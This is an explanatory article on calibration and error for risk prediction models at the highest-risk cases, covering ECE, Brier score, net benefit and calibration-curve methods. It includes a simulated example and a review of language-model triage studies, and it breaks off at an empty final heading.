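# Calibration and error on the highest-risk cases in risk prediction models

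## Predicted risk, true risk and calibration

A risk prediction model is a formula or program that estimates the probability of some harm in each case, such as a patient developing dementia or an ovarian tumour being malignant. Screening programmes use these models to decide which cases to act on, usually by setting an action threshold, the predicted risk above which they intervene. Most cases are at low risk and easy to get roughly right, so a model can look accurate on average while being far off on the few high-risk cases, which matter most.

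### True risk and why nobody sees it

The predicted risk of a case is the model's output, $p = f(x)$, where $x$ is the information the model receives. A model that outputs 0.20 for a patient leaving hospital predicts a 20% chance of readmission. The true risk is the actual probability of the outcome, $q = P(y = 1 \mid z)$, where $y$ is 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it does not, and $z$ is everything relevant about the case, including facts the model doesn't receive. If a patient's true readmission risk is 20%, whether they are readmitted is like the toss of a biased coin that lands heads one time in five.

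Unlike a coin toss, a patient's month after discharge can't be repeated. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, notes that clinical data generally contain a 1 or a 0 for each patient, never a probability. A 0 is consistent with a true risk of 1% or 60%.

A group's average true risk is easier to estimate than one person's, because the share of the group that has the outcome approximates it. This makes it possible to check a model, but the average hides how risk varies within the group. If 450 people out of 1,000 fall ill, perhaps each of them had a 45% risk, or perhaps 450 were certain to fall ill and the other 550 were certain not to. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, describes the same ambiguity in model training. When a model's error is large, nature may be random, or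 it may follow rules too complicated for the model to find, and the size of the error does not distinguish the two. Researchers know true risks only where they set them, as in a simulation, or where they can run the same case many times, as with a single prompt to a language model.

There is also a philosophical doubt about whether each person has one true risk. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers the risk that a man named Sam dies within twelve months. An analyst could look up the death rate among men of Sam's age who smoke as much as he does, then add alcohol, diet and exercise. Each addition may change the answer and shrinks the comparison group, until only Sam remains. Dawid concludes that an individual risk has a value only relative to a stated body of information. This difficulty doesn't arise in a simulated population, because whoever writes the simulation decides what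 information there is.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration gets around the missing true risks by comparing predictions with outcomes. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $v$ that it predicts,

$$P(y = 1 \mid p = v) = v.$$

If a model is perfectly calibrated, 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. A calibration curve plots observed frequency against predicted risk. The curve of a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Where the curve is above the diagonal, the model underestimates risk.

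The calibration slope condenses the curve into one number. Analysts fit the logistic regression

$$\operatorname{logit} P(y=1) = \alpha + \zeta \operatorname{logit}(p), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

on the log-odds of the predictions and read off $\zeta$. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, the usual result of fitting a model too closely to its training data. A slope above 1 means that they sit too close to the average, so that the model tends to put high risks too low and low risks too high. The documentation of CalibrationCurves, a package for the statistics language R, describes this underfitted pattern as the less frequent of the two. It is the one that hides dangerous cases.

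Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) describe four increasingly strict levels of calibration in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, guidance from an international group of methodologists. Mean calibration requires the average predicted risk to equal the overall event rate. Weak calibration also requires the predictions to have the right spread, meaning a calibration slope of 1. Moderate calibration, the definition given above, requires the whole calibration curve to lie on the diagonal. Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to match the observed frequency for every combination of predictor values, which the authors regard as practically unachievable.

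The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the average distance from the diagonal. The analyst sorts cases into groups by predicted risk and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_k - \bar{p}_k\bigr|,$$

where group $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ cases, an observed frequency $\bar{y}_k$ and a mean prediction $\bar{p}_k$. Suppose a model is exactly right on 900 cases and predicts 30% for another 100, of whom 50 have the outcome. The ECE is $0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.02$. The weighting by group size has diluted a 20-point mistake to 2 points.

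The measure has other problems. Its value depends on how cases are grouped, and without groups, a tiny change in the predictions can change it greatly. Gopalan and Hu imagine two equally common kinds of case, one that never has the outcome and one that always does. Predicting 50% for both gives an ECE of zero. Predicting 49.9% for the first kind and 50.1% for the second is, if anything, better, but it raises the ECE to 0.499.

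A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless for identifying who is at high risk. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a model that predicts the population average for everyone. In Dawid's example, a forecaster predicts a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where wet and dry days strictly alternate, and so is calibrated without distinguishing the two. Calibration is also a property of sets of predictions, so it guarantees little when the set is very small. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats calibration as too much to expect for a few grave decisions, such as the choice of a breast cancer treatment.

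The average-for-everyone model lacks discrimination, the ability to rank cases that have the outcome above cases that do not. The usual measure is the c statistic, also known as AUROC:

$$c = P(p_i > p_j \mid y_i = 1,\, y_j = 0),$$

with ties counting one half. If a patient who fell ill had a predicted risk of 30% and one who stayed well had 5%, that pair counts as a success; $c$ is the share of successes over all such pairs, 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Only the order matters. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every prediction of an ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC untouched, even though no woman would then seem to need advanced surgery.

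Real models can also rank patients about equally well while predicting different levels of risk. *Calibration* (2019), an opinion article in *BMC Medicine*, describes a validation of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients. The AUROC was 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At a risk threshold of 20%, QRISK2, which is well calibrated, selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham, which overestimates risk, selects 206.

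### Squared error and the Brier score

The most direct measure of a wrong prediction is its squared error against the true risk, $(p - q)^2$. A prediction of 20% for a case with a true risk of 10% has a squared error of 0.01. Outside simulations nobody can compute this, so analysts put the outcome in place of the true risk and take the average:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

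A case with a predicted risk of 20% contributes 0.64 if the harm happens and 0.04 if it does not. Lower is better.

The two quantities have an exact relation. For a case with true risk $q$, the expected Brier score is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p - y)^2\bigr] = q(1-q) + (p - q)^2.$$

The term $q(1-q)$ is the randomness of the outcome, which no model can remove, and the remainder is the squared error against the true risk. Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026) derive the same split for a whole population in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*. The split implies that the Brier score is a proper score, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. It also implies that, on the same set of cases, the difference between two models' expected Brier scores equals the difference between their squared errors against the true risk, although nobody can observe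 either error alone.

The absolute value of the Brier score is much less informative. In Hoessly's simulations with true risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, predictions equal to the true risks still had a median Brier score of 0.167. For rare outcomes, even an uninformative model can have a low score. Predicting the event rate $\bar{y}$ for everyone gives a score of $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, which is 0.0099 when the event rate is 1%.

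The Brier score also penalises a given gap between predicted and true risk equally at every level of risk and in both directions. Hoessly takes a case with a true risk of 10% and compares predictions of 0% and 25%. The prediction of 0% has the better expected score, 0.1 against 0.1125, although many clinicians would find the overestimate less alarming. Total scores can also hide differences between models. In a large dataset on hospital readmissions within 30 days, Nakatani and Hashimoto found models with similar Brier scores that differed considerably in how widely their predictions varied and in how their errors were related to risk, because these differences cancelled out in the total.

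### A population of 100,000 cases

A simulated population illustrates these definitions, because its true risks are known by construction. It has 100,000 cases at three levels of risk. A warning sign, which could be a symptom, a test result or a line in a file, appears in most of the highest-risk cases, a few of the middle-risk cases and none of the lowest-risk cases.

| True risk | Cases | Expected events | Cases with the sign | Expected events among them |
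|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94,000 | 940 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 500 | 300 | 30 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 700 | 420 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,040 | 1,000 | 450 |

Two models use the sign as their only input, so each can make only two different predictions. Model A predicts 45% when the sign is present and 1.606% otherwise. Model B predicts 25% when it is present and 1.808% otherwise.

Both models predict the correct total of 2,040 events, an average risk of 2.04%. Model A predicts 450 events among the 1,000 cases with the sign and 1,590 among the other 99,000, while Model B predicts 250 and 1,790. Both rank the same 1,000 cases above the same 99,000, so they have the same AUROC, 0.607. This is mediocre because 1,590 of the 2,040 events occur in cases without the sign.

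They differ in calibration. We expect the outcome in 450 of the 1,000 cases with the sign, or 45%, and in 1,590 of the other 99,000, or 1.606%. Model A predicts exactly these risks, so it is perfectly calibrated. It also meets the strong standard, which is easy with a single yes-or-no predictor. If no other information existed, 45% would be the true risk, in Dawid's relative sense, of every case with the sign. But the population contains more information, so Model A still underestimates the risk of every 60% case.

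Model B is not calibrated. Where it predicts 25%, the expected frequency is 45%, and where it predicts 1.808%, the expected frequency is 1.606%. Chance could not explain the gap at 25%, because the number of events among those 1,000 cases has a standard deviation of about 14 and Model B predicts 200 too few. Its calibration slope is 1.35, which indicates that its predictions are too close to the average.

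Several of the usual summary figures barely register the problem. The table sets the two models beside a third that predicts 2.04% for everybody.

| Measure | 2.04% for everybody | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted events | 2,040 | 2,040 | 2,040 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.0200 | 0.0181 | 0.0185 |

An ECE of 0.004 is an average gap of only 0.4 percentage points, but half of it comes from the 20-point error on 1,000 cases. The other half comes from an error of 0.2 points on 99,000 cases. The Brier scores differ by 0.0004. Even predicting every case's true risk would only lower the Brier score to 0.0162, so all four scores, from the ideal forecast to the constant one, lie within 0.004 of each other.

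Scores this close together are normal for rare outcomes. *ITU-DESC* (2026), which presents a dementia risk score for the UK Biobank cohort, reports a Brier score of 0.021 for an outcome with an incidence of 2.27%, compared with 0.022 for predicting the average risk for everyone. The scaled Brier score, which is 1 minus the ratio of those two numbers before rounding, was 0.068. On the same scale, Model A scores 0.093 and Model B 0.073. A perfectly calibrated model can show a modest gain over predicting the average, but so can a model whose predictions are 20 percentage points too low for the highest-risk cases.

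Slopes like Model B's also occur in practice. In *Behavioral and psychosocial indicators for depression and anxiety risk stratification*, an external validation on 1,468 college students, the depression model had a calibration slope of 1.40. It ranked students well, with an AUROC of 0.813, but its Brier score of 0.090 was barely better than the 0.091 obtained by predicting the average risk for every student. The validation supported using the model to rank students, but not reading its output as an individual student's risk.

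## What underestimating the highest risks costs in screening

Model B predicts a 25% risk for 1,000 cases, but 45% of them have the outcome. This error does harm when it puts cases on the wrong side of the risk threshold at which a screening programme intervenes. A programme that intervenes above 10% still acts on these cases, while one that intervenes above 30% acts on none of them. Accuracy therefore matters most for predictions near the threshold.

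### Choosing the action threshold

A programme can make two kinds of mistake. In a miss, it leaves a case alone and the harm happens. In a false alarm, it intervenes although nothing would have happened. Write $M$ for the cost of a miss and $F$ for the cost of a false alarm, each compared with having made the right choice. For a case with risk $p$, doing nothing costs $pM$ on average and intervening costs $(1-p)F$. Intervening is better when

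$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > t = \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

The threshold $t$ depends only on the ratio of the harm of a miss, $M$, to the harm of a false alarm, $F$, since $M/F = (1-t)/t$. Any threshold therefore implies a ratio, even if a programme picked it without considering those harms. A threshold of 30% treats a miss as $0.7/0.3 = 7/3$ times as bad as a false alarm, a threshold of 1% treats it as 99 times as bad, and a threshold of 50% treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

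The loss from a miss, $M$, is the benefit that the programme failed to deliver. It is usually smaller than the full harm of the outcome because interventions don't always work. A less effective intervention makes $M$ smaller, so the threshold should be higher. Halving $M$ raises a threshold of 18% to 30%.

People disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so it makes sense to consider a range of thresholds. Someone who considers a miss four times as bad would set the threshold at 20%, and someone who considers it one and a half times as bad would set it at 40%. If those are the extremes, predictions need to be accurate between 20% and 40%, and errors elsewhere matter only if they move a case into or across that range. Model A predicts 45% for many cases whose true risk is 60%. This large error changes no decision at any threshold below 45%, but it would matter if the programme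 offered a stronger intervention to cases above 50%, because each additional level of response has its own threshold.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit puts misses and false alarms on one scale. For a threshold $t$ and a population of $n$ cases,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \cdot \frac{t}{1-t},$$

where $TP$ (true positives) counts the selected cases that would have the outcome and $FP$ (false positives) counts the false alarms. The factor $t/(1-t)$ equals $F/M$, the price of one false alarm measured in misses. Acting on nobody has a net benefit of zero.

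At a threshold of 30%, Model A selects the 1,000 cases with the warning sign. We expect 450 events and 550 false alarms among them, so the net benefit per 100,000 cases is $450 - 550 \times 3/7 \approx 214$. This is equivalent to finding 214 future events with no false alarms. Model B never predicts more than 25%, so a programme using it selects nobody and has a net benefit of zero. A programme that knew every true risk would select the 1,000 cases at 60% and achieve a net benefit of about 429. Model A achieves half of that because it lacks the information to find the 300 highest-risk cases that don't have the sign.

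A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually alongside two strategies that need no model, acting on everybody and acting on nobody. The table gives some points on the curves for the example, per 100,000 cases.

| Threshold | A miss is as bad as this many false alarms | Model A | Model B | Act on everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1,051 | 1,051 | 1,051 |
| 5% | 19 | 421 | 421 | −3,116 |
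| 10% | 9 | 389 | 389 | −8,844 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 214 | 0 | −39,943 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 83 | 0 | −63,267 |

The two models are equally useful at most thresholds. They differ only between 25% and 45% and in a narrow range just below 2%, where Model B slightly overestimates the risk for cases without the sign and so flags everyone. A programme with a threshold of 10% has no reason to prefer either model, but one with a threshold of 30% gets no benefit from Model B.

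### Why the Brier score does not show the difference

The Brier scores of the two models, the mean squared differences between prediction and outcome, are about 0.0181 and 0.0185. They are so close because the Brier score is itself an average over thresholds, and it includes all of them. To see this, charge $1-t$ for each miss at threshold $t$ and $t$ for each false alarm, which keeps the ratio of costs right. A case that has the outcome and a prediction of $p$ is a miss at every threshold above $p$. Its average cost over all thresholds is

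$$\int_p^1 (1-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2.$$

A case without the outcome is a false alarm at every threshold below $p$, with an average loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}p^2$. This average and the one for a case with the outcome are both half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. Model B's extra loss at thresholds between 25% and 45% adds 0.0004 to its Brier score, which is the whole gap between the two models' scores. Thresholds above 50% account for about 28% of Model A's Brier score, and that part is irrelevant to a programme that would never set its threshold so high. A later section covers scores designed to avoid this by concentrating on one part of the range of thresholds.

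A less useful model can even have the better Brier score. Suppose Model C predicts 70% when the sign is present and 1.606% otherwise. It overestimates the risk when the sign is present, and its Brier score of 0.0187 is worse than Model B's. Yet at a threshold of 30% it selects the same 1,000 cases as Model A and has the same net benefit of 214, while Model B's net benefit is zero. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* makes the general case by comparing four models with the same AUROC of 0.75 for an event with a prevalence of 20%. One model is well calibrated, one overestimates risk, and two underestimate it to different degrees.

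### When only the ranking matters

Many programmes have a fixed number of places instead of a risk threshold. If an outreach team can visit 1,000 people, it visits the 1,000 with the highest predictions. Models A, B and C all rank the same 1,000 cases highest, so the team reaches the same 450 future events with any of them. A badly calibrated model with 500 future events in its top 1,000 would be more useful than all three. In this setting it is reasonable to ignore calibration and choose the model whose highest predictions include the most future events.

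This setting may not always apply, because somebody has to decide how many places there should be. A manager using Model B would expect 250 events among the 1,000 people visited. At a threshold of 30%, that implies a net benefit of $250 - 750 \times 3/7 \approx -71$, so the visits look worse than doing nothing and the manager has reason to cut the team. The true net benefit is 214. Rankings also fail when predictions from two models are used to fill the same places. If one hospital uses Model A and its neighbour uses Model B, patients with the sign have a predicted risk of 45% in the first hospital and 25% in the second. A shared waiting list sorted by predicted risk would put all of the first hospital's patients with the sign ahead of the second's, although their risks are identical.

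### The cost of false alarms

Raising every prediction would not solve the problem, because overestimates also cause harm. At a threshold of 50%, Model C still selects 1,000 cases, and its net benefit is $450 - 550 = -100$, so the programme would do better without a model. In the British comparison of cardiovascular risk models described earlier, the model that overestimated risk selected nearly twice as many men for treatment as the well-calibrated one.

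Net benefit gives every false alarm the same weight. This is a simplification, because false alarms do more harm when they fill up a service that other people need, and less when people ignore the advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that such tools recommended too much care in 8% to 29% of assessments and too little in 2% to 17%. In one of the underlying studies, 60% of the users who received needlessly urgent advice intended to follow it.

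### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is a kind of screening. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means recommending more urgent care than the patient needs. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that, among other things, advises people on how soon to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine* the following month.

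Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results. The team ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative made a misleading remark, and whether the patient faced obstacles such as a lack of insurance. Every prompt asked for one of four letters, each standing for a level of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had independently set the right level for each vignette, and for half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

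In the vignettes with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health chose correctly in 93% of responses at the second level of urgency and 77% at the third. At the lowest level it was right in only 35%, mostly because it recommended a doctor's appointment to people who could have stayed at home. At the highest level it was right in 48%, and in the other 33 of 64 responses it told patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Errors at the ends of the scale can only go towards the middle, but they were much more common there than at the middle levels. The paper's supplement reports under-triage in 9% of all 480 responses to these vignettes, an average that hides how common it was at the highest level.

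However, the 52% comes from only four clear-emergency vignettes, which covered two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses, and the other five all came from the version of the ketoacidosis case that included laboratory results. When the team added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection), ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right, although the team ran these more than two weeks later and the underlying model may have changed. Pooling the two sets gives an under-triage rate of 17%. The rate depends on the choice of vignettes, so neither number measures how often people with real emergencies get bad advice. A referee also pointed out in the published peer review file that the 16 variations mostly left the recommendation unchanged, so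 the 960 responses were not really separate tests.

The urgency categories in these results are not predicted risks, because each combines an estimate of the danger with a judgment about how much danger justifies a trip to hospital. A response of "24 to 48 hours" to a dangerous asthma attack could come from too low an estimate or too high a threshold, and the chosen letter alone isn't enough to tell which. The explanations suggest that too high a threshold sometimes plays a part. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's carbon dioxide level was an early sign of poor ventilation, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. ChatGPT Health was also asked for a confidence between 0 and 100%, but this was confidence in the chosen letter, not an estimate of the patient's risk. It averaged 79% for correct responses and 76% for incorrect ones,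 and within a single vignette it had no detectable relation to whether the response was correct.

The pattern carries over, and so does the unequal harm from the two mistakes. Answers sit too close to the middle, like the predictions of a model with a calibration slope above 1, and this does the most damage in the rare cases at the top. Neither problem shows up in a good average.

The same paper also tested when ChatGPT Health displays a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. In seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, the banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 vignettes. It appeared more reliably for patients who had not thought of a method than for those who had. For one patient who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also contained normal test results.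 If an alert fires more often for lower-risk people than for higher-risk ones, it ranks them in the wrong order, and changing its threshold won't fix that.

### The dispute over the test

The most detailed criticism concerns the requirement to answer with a single letter. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the 60 vignettes through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not through ChatGPT Health. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in 17% of responses, all in the asthma case without test results. When the researchers rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. Requiring a letter in answer to the same rewritten messages lowered it to 21%.

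The free-text answers were less alarming than the 50% figure suggests, because every one that counted as under-triage still recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two, typically the same day. Many also gave a condition for going to the emergency department at once, such as a high glucose reading, but the two language models that graded the answers had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions. Across all the free-text answers, 60% made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. In an earlier experiment by the same group, with a differently written asthma case, the effect was reversed. Three models chose the emergency letter in 0% to 24% of runs but recommended emergency care every time in their own words. The answer format therefore matters a great deal, but not in a consistent direction. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge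 that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored.

They also question the answer key, because the physician who audited their results did not think the asthma case had to go to the emergency department. Three physicians working from published guidelines had judged that it did, and their agreement was high across the whole set of vignettes. One auditor is not enough to overturn them, but asthma accounts for most of the headline figure, so the disagreement is a reason to put more weight on the ketoacidosis failures, which were fewer and harder to excuse.

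OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower made a related objection, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), the company said that it had built the tool for conversations with follow-up questions, that only a limited number of users had access, and that it was still working on safety before a wider release.

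The objection is partly fair, but real conversations bring their own problems. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, reports on an Oxford study in which only 43% of participants chose the right next step after discussing medical scenarios with chatbots. One participant described "the worst headache I've ever had" and was told to go to the emergency room. Another described the same case without that phrase, and the chatbot suggested taking aspirin and staying at home. OpenAI replied that the study had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns.

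### Later triage studies

In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who was not involved in the ChatGPT Health study, concludes more broadly that language models are "least safe at the clinical extremes". Two scenarios are too few to establish that claim, and later studies only partly support it.

The most favourable evidence comes from urology. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) submitted 50 vignettes, half of them emergencies, three times each to six models in August 2026, with no required answer format. Four models, including ChatGPT, recognised every emergency in every run, and the weakest recognised 93%. False alarms made up 4% or less of the non-emergency responses. The models had more trouble telling patients who needed an ordinary appointment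 from those who could stay at home. Cai and colleagues point out that always sending people to the emergency department would have missed no emergencies but wrongly referred the other 25 patients. They suggest that conditions with conspicuous features, such as testicular torsion, may be easier to recognise, which would fit ChatGPT Health's perfect score on textbook emergencies.

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 patient questions on respiratory topics, 50 each at low, moderate and high risk, to three models in July 2026. Physicians graded the answers against a standard written in advance, without knowing which model had produced each one. Among the high-risk questions, all of which called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok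 4.1 22%. The share of clinically acceptable answers fell as the risk rose for all three models, from 96% to 90% to 78% for ChatGPT-5.5 and from 88% to 76% to 58% for Grok 4.1. The individual percentages are imprecise because each risk group had only 50 questions.

In *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight language model on records from a Korean children's emergency department, where nurses assign each patient one of five levels of urgency. They compared it with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that used only the structured data, such as vital signs. Of the 251 most urgent patients among 14,832 test cases, the language model placed only 38.2% at the right level, and XGBoost placed 52.2%. Few of these errors were extreme, since each model placed only 4 of the 251 in the two least urgent levels. One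 of the language model's four was an 18-year-old with a history of mood disorder, whose notes contained the abbreviation "DI". The model interpreted it as diarrhoea instead of drug ingestion.

Lee and colleagues designed the language model's training to penalise under-triage more than over-triage. The model over-triaged more often as a result, in 26.6% of all cases against 14.5% for XGBoost. They warn that in a busy department this could send many children with minor problems to areas meant for serious ones, adding to crowding and staff workload. When they rebalanced the urgency levels and doubled the amount of training in a second run, overall accuracy fell from 58.6% to 36.1%.

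Which model is better depends on the action threshold. If the three most urgent levels count as emergencies, the language model missed 1,128 emergencies and XGBoost missed 1,542, a difference of 414. The language model also raised 2,415 false alarms, compared with XGBoost's 1,233, or about 2.9 additional false alarms for each miss it avoided. The language model is therefore the better choice for a department that considers a miss more than 2.9 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold below about 26%. At the 30% threshold in the simulated example, XGBoost is better. This calculation treats all missed emergencies as equally bad, so a department worried mainly about the most urgent children would also want to count level-1 cases separately.

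The table collects the results for the most urgent cases in each study.

| Study | Most urgent cases | Responses that placed them lower |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, asthma and ketoacidosis | 4 vignettes, 64 responses | 52% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, textbook emergencies | 8 vignettes, 128 responses | 0% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, asthma and ketoacidosis | 4 vignettes, six other models | 17% to 50%, depending on format |
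| Cai and colleagues, urology | 25 vignettes, six models | 0% to 7% |
| Xiao and colleagues, respiratory questions | 50 questions, three models | 8% to 22% |
| Lee and colleagues, children's emergency department | 251 patients, two models | 48% and 62% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks differ. Cai and colleagues used three broad categories. The Korean scale has five, so placing a child one level too low counts as an error even if the department would still have treated the case as an emergency. The difficulty of the cases probably matters at least as much. Models did best where the danger was obvious from the description, and worse where it depended on how the illness was likely to develop or on signs that a nurse can see but a written note may leave out.

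## Checking the high end of a calibration curve

In the triage studies, physicians had decided in advance how urgent each case was, so every answer could be marked right or wrong. A predicted probability can't be marked that way, so analysts rely on the calibration curve. The usual settings for drawing the curve work best in the range where most cases fall. Model B predicts 25% for a group in which 45% have the outcome, but that group is only 1% of cases. Some settings average this error with so many other cases that it barely shows, and others make it hard to distinguish from noise.

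The procedure has six steps:

1. Set aside cases that played no part in building the model.
2. Sort them by predicted risk and either divide them into groups or fit a smooth curve. Keep a separate group for the flagged cases, those above the action threshold.
3. Plot each group's observed frequency against its average prediction, with a 95% interval.
4. Show how many cases and events lie at each level, for example with a histogram under the curve.
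5. Replot the sparse end on log-odds axes if the high risks are close to 0 or 100%.
6. Calculate summary figures last, and report them beside the curve.

### Held-out data

Checking a model on its own training data makes it look better than it is. A standard logistic regression predicts exactly as many events as occurred in the data used to fit it, and its calibration slope there is exactly 1, however badly it overfits.

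Calibration often looks different on new data. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients with known true risks and trained several kinds of model on samples of up to 3,000. The better methods included a penalised logistic regression and two pretrained neural networks. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 10% or 30%, these three methods produced a model with nearly the right average, intercept and slope from 63% to 83% of the training samples. At an event rate of 3%, they did so from only 35% to 50%.

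The held-out cases should also come from the population the programme will screen. Ebrahim tested the models on real sepsis data in which the event rate was 4.9% in one population and 19% in the other, and every model got the average risk badly wrong. Records from a programme that already acts on the model's predictions can also mislead, because successful interventions prevent some of the events among flagged cases. This lowers the top of the curve and can hide an underestimate.

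### Equal-width and equal-count groups

Equal-width groups divide the scale into intervals such as 0–10% and 10–20%. In the example population of 100,000, this puts 99,000 of Model B's cases in the first group and 1,000 in the third, which makes the 20-point error obvious. But in a validation sample of 500, the third group would have about five cases. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes the same crowding in neural networks, where one or two groups out of 10 or 20 usually determine most of the ECE.

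Equal-count groups avoid nearly empty intervals, and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that they also give a less biased ECE in simulations based on image classifiers. But they are a poor choice for the high end. With ten groups of 10,000 in the example population, the top group combines the 1,000 cases that have the sign with 9,000 low-risk ones. Its average prediction is 4.1% and its observed frequency is 5.9%, so a 20-point error among the cases with the sign looks like a 2-point error at low risk. A hundred groups would isolate those cases, but in a smaller sample each group's observed frequency would be very noisy.

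The choice of grouping can matter more than the miscalibration. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) compared the two kinds of grouping on the same confidence ratings from language models, and the ECE differed by up to 0.037, about nine times Model B's ECE. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 92 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width groups and got three very different curves. They found that equal-count groups were also unstable, typically because several cases with the same prediction fell on a boundary between groups.

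For screening, it is better to fix the group boundaries in advance at risks that matter for decisions. If reasonable thresholds range from 20% to 40%, the groups might be 20–30%, 30–40% and everything above 40%, with lower risks divided more coarsely. The analyst can merge a group that has too few cases with a neighbouring one, but should report this because averaging over the larger group can hide an error.

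### Smooth curves

Loess, or local regression, avoids group boundaries. At each predicted risk it fits a line or a shallow curve to the nearest cases, giving the closest ones the most weight. The analyst chooses the share of cases in each fit, known as the span. Austin and Steyerberg (2013), in *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models*, found that a span of 75% worked well in simulations, though the patterns were clearer with larger samples and more common outcomes. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), written for insurance pricing, gives 10% or 20% as typical. A small span produces a wiggly curve in which it can be hard to tell noise from real miscalibration, while a large one smooths over local errors.

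Both problems are worse at the top of the curve. The highest prediction has neighbours only below it, and if 1% of cases are at high risk, even a 10% window has to include many low-risk cases. The weighting reduces their influence but adds no information about the high-risk cases. Restricted cubic splines, the other common method, join several cubic curves and make the ends straight lines. Software commonly starts the last straight line at about the 95th percentile of predictions. If only 1% of cases are flagged, they all lie on that line, and less extreme cases help to set its slope.

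### Isotonic reliability diagrams

Isotonic regression assumes only that the observed frequency never falls as predicted risk rises, so the analyst doesn't have to choose groups or a span. The algorithm goes through the cases in order of predicted risk and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-risk one has the lower observed frequency. This produces a staircase whose steps serve as the groups. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend the method because two analysts with the same data will always draw the same diagram. However, when almost every case has a different prediction, the error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times when there are only a few distinct predictions.

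The assumption fails if the model ranks cases wrongly, and the method also overfits at both ends. At the highest prediction, the estimate is the largest of the top case's outcome, the average of the top two, the average of the top three, and so on. If the top case has the outcome, the curve ends at 100%. For a perfectly calibrated model whose highest prediction is 45%, this happens in 45% of validation samples. At the lowest prediction, the estimate tends to be too low, so noise alone can make a good model appear to underestimate high risks and overestimate low ones. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* therefore advises merging the lowest groups together and the highest groups together.

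### Intervals and case counts

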